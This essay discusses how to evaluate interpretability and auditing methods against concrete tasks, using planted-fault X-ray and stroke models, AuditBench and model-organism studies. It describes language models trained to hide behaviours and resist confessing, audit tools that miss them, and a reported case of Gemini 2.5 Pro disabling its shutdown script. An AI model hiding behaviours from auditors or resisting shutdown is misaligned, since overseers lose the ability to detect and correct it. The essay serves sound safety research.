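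The 8% is hard to interpret by itself because, as Nanda's team acknowledges, changing a model's activations may make it behave badly for unrelated reasons. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would show how much of the increase came from the disturbance alone.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a broader standard, under which research is actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They assess how precisely the research specifies the action and how well it demonstrates the benefit. A claim such as "this could improve safety" is vague and untested, whereas "remove the hospital tags from the X-rays and retrain" is a specific recommendation that a researcher could support by showing that the retrained model makes fewer errors at other hospitals.

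Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to name their audience, because a policymaker can't act on the same output as an engineer. They also object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another. A method for changing a model's behaviour should do better than prompting or retraining, work on other models too, and leave unrelated abilities intact. An explanation for users should improve their decisions.

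Taken literally, their definition implies that an audit is not useful if it finds nothing wrong, since a hospital that already planned to use the model would go ahead as before. But the audit was useful if it would have stopped the hospital from using a bad model. To test this, researchers need to try the audit on both faulty and sound models.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a hospital is considering using saliency maps to catch X-ray classifiers that rely on something they should ignore. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, show how to build the test cases. Their classifiers estimate bone age from hand X-rays. To create a faulty one, they paste a hospital's tag onto the training images of children who haven't reached puberty. To confirm the fault, they add the tag to images that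 the model puts in other classes and count how many switch to "pre-puberty". A model counts as faulty if more than 85% switch, and as normal if fewer than 10% switch for each cue tested.

The hospital wants to know whether the maps help its engineers decide which classifiers to reject. It recruits engineers who don't know about the tag and gives each of them 30 minutes per model. Half of them, chosen at random, work with only the X-rays and predictions, as a no-explanation baseline.

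A stated task also needs a baseline that involves no interpretability. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a simple statistical screen for text classifiers, which we can adapt to X-rays. Suppose that, among older children, the model wrongly answers "pre-puberty" for 30 of 100 images with the tag and 20 of 400 without it. The gap between 30% and 5% is about 7.5 times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the tagged images might also come from a different scanner. Pasting the tag onto untagged images and running the model again would settle whether the tag causes the errors, much as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends.

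Suppose the hospital tests 20 faulty and 20 clean classifiers and gets these results:

| Method | Faulty models rejected | Clean models rejected | Correct decisions out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 9 | 3 | 26 |
| Saliency maps | 14 | 8 | 26 |
| Statistical screen | 17 | 1 | 36 |

The maps helped catch five more faulty models but caused five more false alarms, so the number of correct decisions didn't change. A test with only faulty models would have made the maps look like a clear success. If the hospital considers a missed fault three times as bad as a needless rejection, the maps help, with a weighted error total of 6 × 3 + 8 = 26, compared with 11 × 3 + 3 = 36 for predictions alone. A score for one task can therefore still depend on weights, but here the hospital can base them on the consequences of each mistake.

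The screen is best by either score, with a penalty of 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. But it works only if someone has listed hospital tags as a cue to check, while a map might draw attention to a cue nobody had listed. The result also covers only visible tags on bone-age images, with these engineers and this time limit, so it would not justify a claim about faults that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

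Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend each of several dog-breed classifiers for use. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. None of the explanations was effective for participants who didn't know what to look for. Among those who did, the only kind that helped measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has specified, and it helped only with visible cues.

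*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown cues after all. The two findings are compatible because *EDS* scores the explanation methods rather than people's decisions, and an explanation can contain a sign of the fault that people fail to notice.

### Blind audits of models with planted faults

In November 2026, Liu and Yang published *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, an audit of both faulty and clean models. They trained eight models to predict how patients would fare after a stroke, then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy. Some flaws lowered the predicted risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor such as age, and some added a jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. The lowered risks and the jumps were large enough to change a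 predicted risk of 50% to 27% or, for upward jumps, 73%.

The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could request predictions from the models but not look inside them. Its instructions named the three kinds of problem without mentioning that anyone had planted them. It audited each model three times, taking a median of 16 minutes. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before the first run and had a program apply them.

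The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 models rather than 72 independent tests, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws. But the script had a list of established risk factors, and Liu and Yang knew what kinds of flaw to look for.

False alarms were a bigger problem. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one fault, so a hospital that rejected every model with a reported fault would reject nearly all the good ones. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check set in advance, mostly because the jump was real but small. Another program could filter out reports of small jumps. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

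Language models are harder to audit because they can do so many things. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to disclose it. A second language model then investigated each version and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. When the investigator could use only ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

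The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It automatically generated many opening passages and had the model continue them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because it produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some versions had learned it from documents describing it and others from examples of it, and each then went through either weaker or stronger training against confessing. For versions trained on documents and given the weaker training, the five tools that use a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the same tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat.

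Allowing ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones favours an investigator that suspects everything. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) shows how serious this can be by testing a blind auditor on answers from an ordinary model with no planted behaviour. When the model's instructions forbade it to deny having a hidden goal, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of cases that it had none. With two other prompts, the auditor did so in about half.

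### Planted and natural behaviour

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of the planting method more closely. A "model organism" is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study it. The team used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, and adjusted the training so that versions with the same habit showed it about equally often. Even so, how well four tools for examining the models' internals worked varied greatly with the training method. The habits were often harder to find when the team had mixed them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how real faults arise.

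A tool's score on planted faults may partly reflect how the researchers planted them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes several measures of how realistic a model with planted faults is, and finds that they correlate with how easy the model is to audit. It also warns that researchers could train models to do well on those measures without making the models more realistic.

Another solution is to study behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30.

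Karvonen and colleagues then asked another language model to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. This predictor saw the conversation and, in some conditions, could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, although the same kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to find because it appears in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. The natural causes were already in the prompt, and the tools rarely indicated which part of it mattered.

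This is stronger evidence about everyday behaviour than the audits provide, but the task isn't useful in itself, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues defend it as a substitute for questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. They barred the tools from changing the model's activations, so the result doesn't cover steering.

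### Success without understanding

A script can find every planted flaw in a stroke model without helping anyone understand the rest of the model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers can't pursue both understanding and task scores, because working on scores displaces work on understanding. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a related argument, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

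Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It also replies that understanding can itself be the task, since anyone who understands a model should be able to predict something about it. In one of the team's experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers specified that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

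The successful prediction is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, at least in this setting. It doesn't show how the model weighs conflicting instructions, and several accounts of its internal workings would predict the same result.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A test must be able to prove the claim wrong, the finding must hold up in repeated runs and on different kinds of input, and the claim should help researchers anticipate failures they haven't yet seen. In one example, a translation model has learned from data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "doctor" might represent the profession or the gender, and researchers would need an example from outside that data, such as a sentence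 about a female doctor, to tell which.

Lee and colleagues find that many current claims do not meet these standards. Changing a feature from a sparse autoencoder often affects several behaviours at once, or has different effects on similar inputs. Their standards complement a task score, because a high score shows only that a method worked. A test with female doctors checks whether the explanation for its success is right.

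### Tuning, new tasks and unforeseen uses

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely favourable review of the DeepMind post, describes this as the main risk of proxy tasks. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test but miss every more careful liar. The team recommends continuing to look for ways a method could succeed at the task without serving the goal, and replacing the task when this happens.

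Keeping the models used for development separate from those used for the final test would also help. In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders had their most striking success with a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. Investigators identified this in 8 of 16 runs with an autoencoder and 1 of 16 without. But that model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so the result is weaker evidence of how the autoencoder would do on a new model. Two tools that don't use the model's internals did better, with 15 of 16.

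Tuning doesn't always produce a good score. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model adjust the prompts and settings for each of their tools overnight, but the tools still didn't help.

A harder problem is that every new user, fault and type of model needs another test, so evaluators face a large design space again. *AuditBench* required 56 × 13 × 16 = 11,648 runs to compare 13 configurations of tools, mostly with one investigator and one base model. Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to show that results carry over to other models and settings, which means more tests. The hospital, however, needs only the few tests relevant to its own decision. Testing on a stated task therefore saves work for someone with one decision to make, but saves much less for a company that wants to sell the same tool to every hospital.

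Nobody can write a test for a use they haven't thought of, and Nanda's team considers sparse autoencoders most useful for discovering things that researchers didn't know to look for. The team recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, then confirming the discovery with a task, which researchers can choose afterwards. Choosing the task afterwards may make the method look better than it is, so the confirmation should at least use new examples.

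Discoveries also need a baseline. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers. They found that the language model Claude Opus could guess all four causes from descriptions of the behaviours alone.

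*The Standard Interpretable Model* objects instead that earlier proposals, including Doshi-Velez and Kim's, don't show how to derive interpretable models or metrics from their principles. A task score does give little guidance on design. If saliency maps don't help the engineers, the result doesn't show what to build instead. But a clinical trial doesn't show chemists how to design a drug either, and we still want the trial. Nanda's team says it would welcome a complex method from any theory if it worked on an important task. We could test a model built from *The Standard Interpretable Model*'s premises on the same task as the saliency maps.

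### What a task result allows us to claim

Liu and Yang also asked their auditor to search the eight clean models for relationships that doctors wouldn't expect. It proposed 601, and only 11% held in patients who joined the stroke trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. After Liu and Yang discarded those that failed a check on the original data, 33% of the rest held. A simple regression scan did about as well, at 30%.

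The same auditor was therefore very good at finding large flaws but no better than a standard statistical method at finding new medical knowledge. A single score for both tasks would hide this difference, but judging methods task by task means giving up on a ranking that holds for every purpose.

Success at a stated task gives us claims that other people can check. For example, Liu and Yang report that, with about 16 minutes and no access to a model's internals, GPT-6 Astra found 23 of 24 large flaws in models that predict stroke outcomes. It had been told which three kinds of flaw to look for. Another team could repeat the audit with the same models or change one condition, such as by not telling the auditor the kinds of flaw. The one flaw the auditor missed was the smallest of the reversed effects, so a hospital that worries about errors of that size would need to run its own test.
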